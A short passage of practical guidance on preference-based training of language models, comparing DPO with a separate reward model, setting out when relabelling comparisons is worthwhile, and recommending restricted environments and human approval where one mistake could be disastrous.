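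DPO is a reasonable choice for modest changes to a capable model when developers have many comparisons that resemble the model's future use and bad responses do little harm. They should test the trained model on paraphrases and translations, where implicit rewards are weakest. A separate reward model is more useful when there are few comparisons, wording or language will vary, or someone will later need to find out whether a failure came from the reward or the policy.

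Relabelling is worthwhile in a long training run that takes the policy far from its starting model, if the policy's mistakes can be reversed and the judges can recognise them. Each round should keep the old comparisons and include some responses from other models, so that the policy does not determine everything the judges see. If both responses in most new pairs have the same conspicuous feature, collecting more such pairs will not show whether judges want it.

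When a single mistake could be disastrous, relabelling comes too late and DPO adds no protection. Developers then need to train the policy in a simulation or a restricted environment, and to have people or separate safeguards approve its most consequential actions before it takes them.
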